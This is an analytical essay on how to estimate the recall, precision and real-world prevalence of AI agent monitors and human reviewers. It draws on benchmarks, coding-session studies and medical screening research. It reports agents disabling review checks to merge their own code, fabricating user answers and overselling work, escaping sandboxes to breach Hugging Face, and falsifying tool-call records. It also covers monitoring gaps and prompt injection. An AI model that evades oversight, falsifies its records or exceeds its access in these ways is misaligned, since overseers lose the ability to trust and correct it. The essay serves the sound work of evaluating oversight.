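The full classifier blocked 83% of the 52 real dangerous actions and 0.4% of ordinary calls, so a block has a likelihood ratio of about 208. The ratio for the first stage alone is only 11 (93.4% divided by 8.5%). Adding the second stage therefore makes a block much stronger evidence of a dangerous action, but the classifier also misses more of these actions.

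On AmPermBench, the ratio is 0.96 for all actions and 0.93 for those that the classifier received. Of the 160 actions the classifier received, 57% were dangerous, compared with 55% of the 49 it blocked. Knowing that the classifier had blocked an action was therefore almost no help in judging whether the user had authorized it.

This average hides large differences between the four chores:

| Chore | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked | Likelihood ratio |
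| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canceling jobs | 17 of 32 (53%) | 6 of 57 (11%) | 4.5 |
| Deleting branches | 17 of 22 (77%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 1.1 |
| Restarting services | 3 of 4 (75%) | 13 of 40 (33%) | 0.8 |
| Artifact cleanup | 78 of 84 (93%) | 1 of 4 (25%) | 0.3 |

For canceling jobs, a block was moderately informative about whether an action was dangerous. The likelihood ratios for restarting services and artifact cleanup are unreliable because each chore had only four actions in one of the two classes, dangerous or harmless. Artifact cleanup still has a large effect on the overall ratio, because it supplied 59% of the dangerous actions and less than 4% of the harmless ones. Without it, the overall ratio would be 1.8 instead of just under 1, so that result partly reflects how many actions each chore happened to generate.

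The ratio of 208 has a different problem, because its recall and false positive rate come from different sets of cases. People had picked out the 52 dangerous actions as overreaching, while the 10,000 ordinary calls probably include few that resemble them. The ratio therefore shows that the classifier can distinguish a known overreach from routine work, but not how well it distinguishes a deletion the user wanted from a similar one the user didn't want. Medical studies that recruit patients and healthy controls separately have the same weakness.

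With that caution, the published rates imply a precision of 68% if one call in 100 is dangerous and 17% if one in 1,000 is. In the second case, 100,000 calls would include 100 dangerous ones. The classifier would block 83 of them and about 400 harmless calls.

Precision could be lower than 17% for a team whose agents mostly manage shared infrastructure. If 5% of the team's harmless calls were as ambiguous as those in AmPermBench, the false positive rate would be about 2%. With one dangerous call in 1,000, precision would then be 4%, even if recall stayed at 83%. Recall would probably be lower too, since this team's dangerous calls would also be more ambiguous.

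### A miss rate from 52 actions

The 17% miss rate is the only one in the table that comes from real work, but it is based on so few actions that its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. Testers would need roughly 220 actions, four times as many, to narrow the interval to about five points either side.

For the 1,000 generated leaks, the interval is only 4.4% to 7.3%. It doesn't overlap with the interval for the real actions, so the generated leaks are very likely easier for the classifier to catch. AmPermBench's interval is 73.8% to 87.4%. Ji and colleagues calculated it by resampling whole prompts, because actions from the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, and treating them as independent would make the interval too narrow.

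The uncertainty affects the number of missed actions much more than it affects precision. If one call in 1,000 is dangerous, the classifier would let through between 9 and 30 dangerous calls per 100,000. Precision would vary only from 15% to 19%, because recall has little effect on it when dangerous calls are rare.

The first stage's miss rate of 6.6% is harder to explain because it doesn't match a whole number of misses out of 52. Three misses would be 5.8%, and four would be 7.7%. An average over several runs or a test set of a different size could produce 6.6%, but Anthropic doesn't explain the figure. If it is an average over runs, the repetition reduces the noise from the classifier's inconsistency but not the uncertainty from testing so few actions.

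The engineers also tuned the first stage on the same 52 actions so that it would catch more of them than the second stage did. The classifier may therefore do worse on new actions than on these. This affects the 17% as well as the 6.6%, since actions that the first stage allows never reach the second.

The confidence interval also doesn't account for any bias in how people found the 52 cases. In their abstract, Ji and colleagues describe the 17% as a rate on production traffic, which makes it sound more representative than a small selected sample can be.

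### What if some of the ordinary calls were dangerous?

Anthropic doesn't explain how it labeled the 10,000 ordinary calls. If it treated all of them as harmless, any correct blocks counted as false positives.

A false positive rate of 0.4% means that the classifier blocked about 40 of the calls. This table shows how many of those blocks would have been correct if the traffic had contained some dangerous calls and the classifier had caught 83% of them:

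| Dangerous calls among the 10,000 | Correct blocks | False blocks | True false positive rate | True precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 0.40% | 0% |
| 10 | 8 | 32 | 0.32% | 21% |
| 30 | 25 | 15 | 0.15% | 62% |

Taking the 0.4% at face value gives a precision of 17% for the second row and 38% for the third. Both are too low, and the error grows with the number of dangerous calls.

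Geneticists have a similar problem when they test methods for finding disease-causing genes. They often treat every gene outside a list of known causes as irrelevant, although some may be unconfirmed causes. *Imperfect gold standard gene sets yield inaccurate evaluation* explains that this always makes precision look too low, as long as the listed genes are correct. *Estimating classification accuracy in positive-unlabeled learning* (Ramola, Jain and Radivojac, 2019) found that accuracy estimates from such data can be badly wrong, depending on how many positives the unlabeled cases contain.

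For auto mode, the assumption would inflate the measured false positive rate and hide misses. In the second row, the classifier would let about two dangerous calls through, and the test would record them as correct approvals. The test could not measure recall, however many calls it included.

The 40 blocks also limit how common dangerous calls could have been. If one call in 100 had been dangerous, a classifier with 83% recall would have blocked about 83 dangerous calls, about twice the 40 calls it blocked in total. If all of the calls were counted as harmless and recall was 83%, fewer than one call in 200 was dangerous. The implied precision of 68% would then apply only where agents overreach more often than they did in the employees' sessions. Checking the 40 blocked calls by hand would show how many were blocked correctly, and at ten minutes each it would take less than a day.

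## How common is misbehavior in real use, and how much of it is missed?

Predicting a monitor's precision requires an estimate of prevalence. That estimate has to come from real sessions, because the makers of a test set choose its share of attacks. Alerts from a monitor already in use aren't enough, because they don't show the misbehavior it missed.

Suppose a monitor reads 1,000,000 sessions and flags 1,000 of them, and reviewers confirm that 200 of the flags are correct. If the monitor missed nothing, prevalence is 0.02% and recall is 100%. If it missed 1,800 harmful sessions, prevalence is 0.2% and recall is 10%. The team would see the same 1,000 alerts in both cases, so to estimate prevalence or recall, it has to check some of the 999,000 sessions the monitor didn't flag.

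### Misbehavior in 8,600 coding sessions

A 2026 study searched 8,600 real coding sessions for two kinds of misbehavior. The sessions came from SWE-chat, a public collection that developers opted into, and from the researchers' own use of coding agents. The cases are realistic because nobody had set the agents up to misbehave.

In one type of behavior, the agent weakened a check on its own work without the user's permission. The study calls this "monitor evasion", although the checks were mostly tests and code reviews. In one session, the project required an approving review before anyone could change its main branch. The agent turned the requirement off, merged its own change, and turned the requirement back on. The merge triggered an automatic deployment.

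The other behavior was overselling, or describing work as more complete or better tested than the session's record supports. In one case, the tool for asking the user questions was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent made up a choice for each and saved them as the user's decisions.

A language model, Claude Opus 5, judged every session against a written rubric for each behavior, recording whether the behavior was present, whether that was a close call, and whether the case was severe. Severe cases had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code reaching production, or were flagrant, as when the agent's reasoning showed it knew a claim was false. The researchers tried the rubrics on 100 random sessions, read cases the judge had called severe, and revised the wording. They also had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, write the best argument that each severe case was innocent and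 then decide whether to overturn the verdict.

The study found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. Some sessions may contain both, so the share with at least one is between 1.9% and 3.7%.

These rates are probably too low. The second model examined only severe cases, so it could remove false positives but couldn't find anything the judge had missed. The rubrics required the judge to treat unclear cases as not severe. The researchers also found it hard to detect lies of omission, such as calling a change ready to merge without mentioning that nobody had run the required review.

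But one user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion cases, possibly because that user's instructions contained many explicit review rules for an agent to break. Without this user, the rate would be around 1%. The rate also depends on which sessions are counted, because an agent can't evade a review in a session that has none. If only 40% of the sessions had a review, the rate among those would be almost 5% with this user included.

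The 2% prevalence that Abbasi and colleagues assumed is close to these figures, but they studied hijacked agents, which this study didn't count. This study is still more relevant to what agents do than the 8% in PreAct-Bench, which describes users' requests.

### Correcting a flag rate for the monitor's errors

If a team knows a monitor's recall r and false positive rate f, it can estimate prevalence from the share of sessions flagged, without reviewing any of them. The flagged share q is made up of true and false alerts:

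q = πr + (1 − π)f

Solving for the prevalence π gives

π = (q − f)/(r − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Suppose a monitor with 80% recall and a 2% false positive rate flags 3% of sessions. The estimated prevalence is (3 − 2)/(80 − 2), or 1.3%. If the false positive rate were 3%, harmless sessions alone would produce all the flags, and the estimate would be zero.

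| False positive rate | Estimated prevalence if 3% of sessions are flagged and recall is 80% |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 3.8% |
| 1% | 2.5% |
| 2% | 1.3% |
| 2.5% | 0.6% |
| 3% | 0% |

The estimate depends less on recall. With a false positive rate of 2%, it is 1.7% if recall is 60% and 1.0% if recall is 100%. A false positive rate above 3% would make the estimate negative. Prevalence can't be negative, so that result would suggest that the monitor raises fewer false alarms in real use than it did in the test.

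When misbehavior is rare, estimating its prevalence requires a very precise false positive rate. If the monitor flagged 20 of 1,000 harmless test sessions, the 95% interval for its false positive rate would be 1.3% to 3.1%. The estimated prevalence could then be anything from zero to 2.2%, even if we knew the recall and the flagged share exactly.

A different case mix can distort the prevalence estimate as much. The monitor described earlier, which flags 1% of routine sessions and 20% of hard negatives, has a false positive rate of about 2% in a test where 5% of the harmless sessions are hard negatives. If the share in real use is 10.5%, the rate is 3%, and a team that still assumed 2% would report a prevalence of 1.3% when there was no misbehavior.

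The same correction applies to the 1.9% from the coding study. If the judge caught 80% of severe sessions and wrongly marked 1% of the rest as severe, the true rate would be 1.1%. If it caught only 50% and wrongly marked 0.2% of the rest, the true rate would be 3.4%. "Around 2%" is a reasonable summary of the judge's results, but the true rate could easily be half or double that.

### When reviewers check only the flags

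A more direct approach is to have people check sessions, but teams normally review only the ones that the monitor flagged. Medicine has the same problem. Few doctors would order a biopsy for a healthy-looking patient whose screening test was negative, so most patients whose disease status was confirmed had a positive test. Calculating accuracy from those patients alone introduces verification bias, which makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low.

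Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction in 1983. It estimates the share of harmful cases separately among flagged and unflagged sessions, then applies each share to all sessions in its group.

In the example with 1,000,000 sessions, suppose the team also checks 5,000 unflagged sessions at random and finds one miss:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All sessions | 1,000 | 999,000 |
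| Sessions checked | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Harmful sessions among those checked | 200 | 1 |
| Estimated harmful sessions in total | 200 | about 200 |

Among the checked sessions, the monitor flagged 200 of the 201 harmful ones, so recall looks like 99.5%. But one miss in the 5,000 unflagged sessions checked implies about 200 misses in all 999,000 unflagged sessions. The corrected recall is 200/(200 + 200), or 50%, and prevalence is 0.04%. The false positive rate falls by a larger factor, from 800/5,799, or 14%, among the checked sessions to 0.08% after the correction.

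The 50% recall estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a single observed miss. The 95% interval for the total number of missed sessions runs from about 5 to 1,110, so recall could be from about 15% to 98%. Precision is 20% regardless of how many attacks the monitor missed, because reviewers checked every flag.

If reviewers checked ten times as many sessions and found ten misses in 50,000, the estimate would still be 50%, but the interval would shrink to roughly 35% to 68%. At ten minutes a session, the extra reviewing would take 7,500 hours.

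The correction assumes that the team chose at random which unflagged sessions to check. If the team checked sessions because users had complained about them, it would probably find more misses per session and underestimate recall.

The reviewers also have to be very accurate. If they mislabel one in 5,000 harmless sessions as harmful, a review of 5,000 sessions will turn up one "miss" on average even if the monitor missed nothing. A team should therefore have a second person check every apparent miss, which takes little time because there are few of them.

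If the monitor produces scores, the team could concentrate on sessions just below the threshold. Suppose 9,000 of the unflagged sessions have borderline scores and 990,000 have low ones. The team checks 2,500 from each group and finds 25 misses in the borderline group and none in the other. That suggests 90 borderline misses and a recall of 69%. But finding no misses in 2,500 low-scoring sessions doesn't rule out about 1,190 misses in that group, in which case recall would be only 14%. Checking borderline sessions is a good way to find examples of misses, but it doesn't help much in ruling out large numbers of attacks to which the monitor gave low scores.

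### When a random check finds nothing

The 1,190 comes from a shortcut called the rule of three. If reviewers check n random sessions and find no harmful ones, the 95% upper limit on the rate of harmful sessions is about 3/n. If the true rate is p, the probability of finding no harmful sessions in the sample is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting that probability to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n.

If the check of 5,000 unflagged sessions had found no misses, the true miss rate could still be as high as 0.06%, or about 600 of the 999,000 sessions. Recall could then be as low as 200/800, or 25%. To show that recall was at least 80%, the team would have to check about 60,000 unflagged sessions without finding a miss, which would take 10,000 hours.

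### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described a system that had monitored its internal coding agents for five months. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the system uses GPT-5.4 Thinking to review an agent's full trajectory, the record of its work and reasoning, within 30 minutes of completion. Of the tens of millions of trajectories reviewed, about 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them because OpenAI staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for conduct such as coherent scheming.

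Even if there were only 20 million trajectories, the monitor raised at most one moderate alert per 20,000. The study of 8,600 coding sessions found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of them, about 380 times that rate. The two rates measure different things. A trajectory may be shorter than a session, OpenAI's agents work under different instructions, and an agent that disables a test may not qualify for a moderate alert. Still, 1.9% of 20 million trajectories would be 380,000 cases, so the definitions, the agents' behavior or the monitor's recall must differ a great deal, though the number of alerts can't show which.

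OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure the monitor's miss rate on real traffic. If there were 30 million trajectories and all 1,000 alerts were correct, reviewers would have to read 90,000 randomly chosen unflagged trajectories without finding a miss to show that the monitor caught at least half of the misbehavior. At ten minutes each, that would take one person about eight years of full-time work.

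OpenAI also tested the monitor on agents that tried to sabotage code changes, and it caught all of them. The company noted that this test was easier than real use in several respects.

### Do employee reports show what a monitor misses?

OpenAI had one piece of evidence about misses in real traffic. The monitor had flagged every case of agent behavior that employees separately reported through internal channels. This comparison avoids the usual form of verification bias because the employees found the cases without starting from the monitor's flags.

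How much it shows depends partly on the number of reports. Even if the employees had reported a random selection of misbehavior, the upper limit on the miss rate under the rule of three would be 15% with 20 reports and 3% with 100.

They almost certainly did not report a random selection. GovAI objects that agreement with employees tells us little if employees catch only the obvious cases. Suppose there are 1,000 cases of misbehavior, distributed like this:

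| Kind of misbehavior | Cases | Reported by employees | Flagged by the monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obvious | 300 | 30 | 300 |
| Subtle | 700 | 0 | 210 |
| Total | 1,000 | 30 | 510 |

In this example, the monitor flags all 30 reported cases, but its recall is only 51%. More reports of the same kind wouldn't reveal the low recall. The monitor also finds 480 cases that nobody reported, much as OpenAI's monitor found additional incidents. Finding these cases makes it useful, but doesn't show that it catches most of the misbehavior.

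The 52 real actions in Anthropic's test of auto mode have a similar weakness, since someone had to notice each one.

### Misbehavior that no monitor reads

Recall normally covers only the sessions that a monitor reads. OpenAI said in March that less than 0.1% of its internal coding traffic was outside the monitor's coverage. In July, OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity evaluations got around the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's reasoning monitors covered most internal coding use and many training runs but did not run on these evaluations.

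The 0.1% figure could therefore have been correct but misleading, because it covered only one category of use. Monitoring coverage also needs to be high where misbehavior is common. If a company monitors 99% of its traffic but half of the harmful sessions are in the other 1%, a monitor with 90% recall catches only 45% of all harmful sessions.

OpenAI later ran its monitors on records from the incident and found them very effective. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had used findings from the investigation to improve the monitor's recall on these kinds of behavior, so it may be less effective in other kinds of incidents. The company now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. In October,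 METR, an organization that evaluates AI risks, helped run an outside stress test that found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring.

Even a random check of every kind of traffic would miss anything the records don't contain. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), METR and the research group Redwood Research investigated the agents involved in the July incident and estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. In roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators reviewed, agents had used techniques that falsified the record of their tool calls. A reviewer who reads a false record may mark a harmful session as harmless, and the correction for verification bias would then overestimate recall.

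### What GovAI asks companies to report

GovAI concludes that OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish enough about their offline monitoring for outsiders to judge how well it works overall. As far as GovAI knows, no other company has published anything about its offline monitoring.

Charnock and colleagues criticize Anthropic over the steps that follow a flag. The company reports catching more than 80% of synthetic attacks, but that rate doesn't cover those steps. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic says it has not extensively evaluated its transcript summaries or the human review, and sometimes changes the filters without checking the effect on recall.

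Losses at each step compound. If a monitor flags 80% of attacks, filters keep 90% of those, and reviewers recognize 90% of the attacks that reach them, the whole process catches 65%. If the monitor reads only 95% of the sessions that contain attacks, the figure falls to 62%.

GovAI recommends that companies:

1. Report what fraction of model outputs they monitor, for each type of deployment.
2. Report what fraction of synthetic attack transcripts reach human review.
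3. Report what fraction of those the reviewers escalate.
4. Report how long it takes to detect an attack.
5. Make synthetic attacks similar to plausible real ones.

Multiplying the first three numbers gives a rough estimate of how many attacks the whole process would catch, as long as attacks are no more common in unmonitored traffic than in monitored traffic. The fourth matters because a monitor that catches every attack a week after it happens prevents little of the immediate harm.

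Following the recommendations would not show how common misbehavior is, because they include neither a random check of unflagged sessions nor a count of confirmed cases. They also don't cover false positives, which determine how much work the reviewers have. A company could add all of this in a few lines by reporting how many sessions it monitored, how many it flagged, how many it confirmed as misbehavior, how many unflagged sessions it checked at random, and how many misses it found.

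Outsiders would still have to trust the figures. Charnock and colleagues propose giving independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, so they can verify reported catch rates and see how many flagged transcripts the filters discard.

### Why testers still need synthetic attacks

Random checks are the best way to learn about fairly common misbehavior, like overselling, but they are nearly useless for misbehavior that occurs in one session in 100,000. A random sample of 5,000 sessions would contain 0.05 such cases on average, so a team would need to check 20 samples of that size to expect one case. With 500 synthetic attacks, the team could measure a recall of 80% to within about 3.5 points.

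With synthetic attacks, testers also know which sessions are harmful, because they made them so, and they can include behavior that no agent has shown yet. A company that waited for real examples of an agent stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) could not test its monitor on that behavior until after a theft.

The 3.5 points cover only sampling error and leave out the much larger uncertainty about how closely synthetic attacks resemble real ones. Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, found that one monitor's miss rate on the same set of tasks ranged from 0.2% to 23%, depending on which synthetic attacks they used. A narrow confidence interval around either figure would not show which is closer to the miss rate on real attacks.

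Synthetic attacks can be unintentionally easy to detect. An agent told to complete a secret "side task" may use that phrase in its reasoning, and a monitor can flag it. Real cases avoid such artifacts, but testers can only collect the ones that somebody spotted. Testers can also put an agent in a situation that tempts it to misbehave and keep the sessions in which it does. Nobody has told the agent to misbehave in these sessions, but the situation may be unlike anything in real use, and the agent may misbehave in only about 1% of attempts.

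A team can review a random sample of unflagged sessions to test whether a catch rate measured on synthetic attacks holds in real use. If the monitor in the earlier example catches 80% of synthetic attacks, its 200 confirmed cases suggest about 250 harmful sessions in total, of which it missed 50. A random check of 5,000 unflagged sessions would then find at least one miss about 22% of the time, so finding one would be weak evidence against the 80% rate. But finding five would be almost impossible if the monitor had missed only 50 sessions, so the team would know that real misbehavior was much harder to catch than the synthetic attacks, or that its reviewers were making mistakes.

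### Why no rate is permanent

All of these methods estimate a rate for a particular period, but an attacker can change that rate overnight with prompt injection. Suppose agents run 10,000 sessions a day and one of them is harmful. An attacker then plants instructions on a web page that agents read in 2% of sessions, and the agent follows them in one in ten of those sessions. That adds 20 harmful sessions a day, which raises prevalence from 0.01% to 0.21%. For a monitor with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%, precision rises from about 8% to 65%.

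An attacker can also do nothing for months, so an audit that finds no misbehavior doesn't show that there will be none next month. Prevalence estimates are therefore more useful for planning reviewers' ordinary workload than for deciding whether a company needs a monitor.

Developers also change the rate, usually without meaning to. IT Brief UK describes an OpenAI agent that received an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it, partly because OpenAI's instructions had encouraged this. After OpenAI rewrote the instructions, similar incidents became less frequent but didn't stop. In an evaluation OpenAI created after the July incident, a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. A prevalence measured in one setting may therefore be badly wrong for the same model in another.

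Changes in prevalence are sometimes easier to estimate than prevalence. If a monitor's recall is 80% and its flag rate rises from 3% to 4%, the Rogan-Gladen formula implies that prevalence rose by 1.3 percentage points, whether the false positive rate is 2% or 3%. An error in the false positive rate almost cancels out because it shifts both prevalence estimates by almost the same amount. This works only if the harmless sessions stay the same. A new model or an unfamiliar type of task could raise the flag rate without any increase in misbehavior, so the team would need to review a sample of the new flags before concluding that its agents were misbehaving more often.

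## Do human reviewers miss more when real problems are rare?

Recalculating precision for a lower prevalence assumes that a given case gets the same verdict however rare attacks are. Abbasi and colleagues explicitly assume that changing the prevalence leaves the scores within each class unchanged. This is reasonable for a program that scores each session separately. But a person often makes the final decision, either by judging a monitor's alerts or by approving an agent's actions, and people tend to miss more problems when problems are rare.

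### Rare targets in the laboratory

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search simulated baggage images for a target. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

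Detection may fall further for even rarer targets. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) analyzed a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items were different objects from the common ones, so some may have been harder to spot regardless of their rarity. Still, the result suggests reviewers could overlook an unusual kind of misbehavior even if misbehavior in general is fairly common.

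### Radiologists reading real mammograms

The best evidence from professionals at work comes from Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a hospital. This raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. Each mammogram went to one radiologist, who didn't know it was a test. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a laboratory session, where the prevalence was 50%.

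The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The false positive rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance.

The two settings also differed in more than prevalence, since the laboratory readers knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, if anything. *The "laboratory" effect* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2008) found that radiologists read the same mammograms better in the clinic than in the laboratory. The setting itself can therefore affect how well radiologists read, and we can't attribute the whole 18-point gap to rarity.

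Other studies found little or no effect. In a 2003 laboratory experiment, David Gur and colleagues found that prevalence did not change radiologists' AUROC. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses at low prevalence, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

### A higher threshold for calling something a problem

The 2003 result is compatible with more misses at low prevalence. Readers can require more evidence before reporting a problem and still rank cases as well as before, which keeps AUROC the same. When Gur and colleagues reanalyzed their data in 2008, they found that readers' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence in a way that fits a stricter threshold at low prevalence.

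Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of attacks and wrongly confirms 10% of harmless cases on a balanced test, and that the reviewer's impressions of each class follow a bell curve. If the reviewer's threshold rises by 0.8 standard deviations when attacks are rare, recall falls to 68% and the false positive rate falls to 1.9%. At 1% prevalence, precision would then be 27%, compared with the 8% predicted from the balanced test. So the usual formula can underestimate a human reviewer's precision when attacks are rare, while the recall measured on the balanced test can be too high.

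Raising the threshold for flagging is often sensible when attacks are rare. To make as few mistakes as possible at 1% prevalence, the same reviewer would need a threshold so high that about 70% of attacks got through. This is a poor policy only because missing an attack usually does far more harm than a false alarm.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a prevalence of 1% to 30% with one near 50%. People's threshold for reporting a target was 1.8 standard deviations higher at low prevalence, a very large effect, with no reliable change in their ability to tell targets from other items. (These standard deviations mostly describe variation between people, so they aren't comparable to the 0.8 above.) The true effect may be smaller, because small studies reported larger shifts than big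 ones, a common sign of publication bias.

The shift was also larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. People reviewing agent alerts rarely get such prompt feedback, so laboratory studies may overstate the problem for them. Without feedback, the threshold can move the other way. In some experiments, people sorting ambiguous items put more of them in a category as real examples of it became rarer. Similarly, a reviewer who hasn't seen a real attack for weeks might start confirming trivial violations.

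A higher threshold may not fully explain the extra misses. In the mammography study, the miss rate rose from 12% to 30% as the false positive rate fell from 27% to 20%. The bell-curve model predicts that a stricter threshold alone would have raised the miss rate to only about 17%. With only 50 cancers and 50 normal mammograms, the discrepancy could be chance, but inattention could also have contributed. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets at 10% or 50% prevalence and attributed most of the misses to drifting attention. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* says that in some circumstances people also fall into a rhythm of answering "nothing there" and respond before they have looked properly.

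### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

People who approve a coding agent's actions are also looking for rare problems. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate could be appropriate if nearly all of the prompts are harmless, but there are signs that many users barely read them. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Even among the developers who read most or all of the agent's code carefully, 61% frequently let some kind of action through with little scrutiny.

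Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to measure how many dangerous actions people catch. The testers worked on a coding task in a test environment and knew that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode's classifier blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused six that it allowed. The other cells follow:

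| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat.

The decline looks like a low-prevalence effect, but the study can't show that rarity caused it, because every tester saw exactly one dangerous command and there was no comparison group that saw them often. By the fiftieth prompt, a tester has more reason to believe that prompts are harmless, but is also more tired and perhaps keener to finish. Tiredness can matter by itself. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* found that readers gave abnormal medical images lower scores as a session went on, even in image sets with many abnormal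 cases.

The stakes were also low, since nobody could lose their own code. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards reduce the low-prevalence effect, so developers protecting a production database might do better than 13.6%. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

A better experiment would put the dangerous command at the same point in every session and vary how many other dangerous commands the tester had already seen. Varying the session length and the payment for catching a dangerous command would then show how much fatigue and stakes matter.

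Some prompts are also hard to judge, even for an alert reader. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions through automatically. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, such as a request to run a setup script that had a routine-looking name but could do anything. People might catch even fewer of these than Anthropic's testers did, because the testers faced a "clearly dangerous" command.

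Anthropic was testing its own product, and published the results when it announced that auto mode would become the default. The vendor recorded the testers' answers, but Anthropic still had influence over the design. Obviously dangerous commands suit a classifier whose rules describe them, and the classifier did far worse on the ambiguous requests in AmPermBench. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier refused ordinary prompts. A tester who refused 13.6% of all prompts at random would have matched the human result.

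Even so, a 75-point gap is too large for these objections to reverse easily, at least for obvious dangers. The programmer Simon Willison accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but pointed out that auto mode still let 11% of the commands through.

### When a monitor flags and a person confirms

If a person must confirm each alert before anyone acts on it, the system stops only the attacks that both the monitor and the person catch. In the tester study, 137 of the 1,053 commands were caught by both the classifier and the tester, so such a system would have a recall of 13%, compared with 89% for the classifier alone. If a refusal by either were enough to stop a command, recall would be 89.6%, so the testers would add almost nothing.

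Assuming that the classifier and the testers make independent errors would overstate how much the testers add. They refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands that got past the classifier were also harder for people to catch.

The 13% is probably too pessimistic for someone who reviews alerts, because reviewers know to look closely at an alert and real attacks are more common among alerts than among all actions. The prevalence a reviewer sees is the monitor's precision, which is still only 1.8% for the monitor with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate when one session in 1,000 is an attack.

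Suppose a company's reviewers behave like the radiologists, catching 88% of attacks on a balanced test but 70% when attacks are rare. If the company tested them on a balanced set, it would predict a combined recall of 0.90 × 0.88, or 79%. The actual recall when attacks are rare would be 0.90 × 0.70, or 63%. Nobody has shown that people reviewing agent transcripts respond to rarity as strongly as radiologists do, but a balanced test would overestimate recall for any reviewer who needs more evidence to report an attack when attacks are rare.

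Better precision could therefore raise the combined recall of the monitor and its reviewers. If a monitor flagged only 80% of attacks but had a false positive rate of 0.1%, 44% of the alerts its reviewers saw would be real. If the reviewers caught 88% of the attacks they saw, combined recall would be 70%, higher than with the monitor that flags more attacks.

A company can measure its reviewers' recall more realistically by slipping known attacks into the ordinary queue at a low rate. Evans and colleagues used this method and suggest it for routine audits. Adding many more attacks might keep reviewers alert, but would probably also cause more false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of reducing the low-prevalence effect. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also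 increased false alarms.

A language model that reviews alerts in place of a person also misses real attacks. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a language model reviewed alerts from a system that detects cyberattacks. It closed about 90% of the false alerts, cutting them from 32.7 a day to about three, but it closed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the system had detected. Recall fell from 53% to between 30% and 37%.

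### Do language-model monitors shift too?

A model that classifies each case in a fresh conversation has no information about earlier cases, so it can't adjust when attacks become rare. Its threshold for flagging a case could still shift if its instructions include an attack rate or if it processes several cases together. Researchers have tested both possibilities, but on tasks other than monitoring agents.

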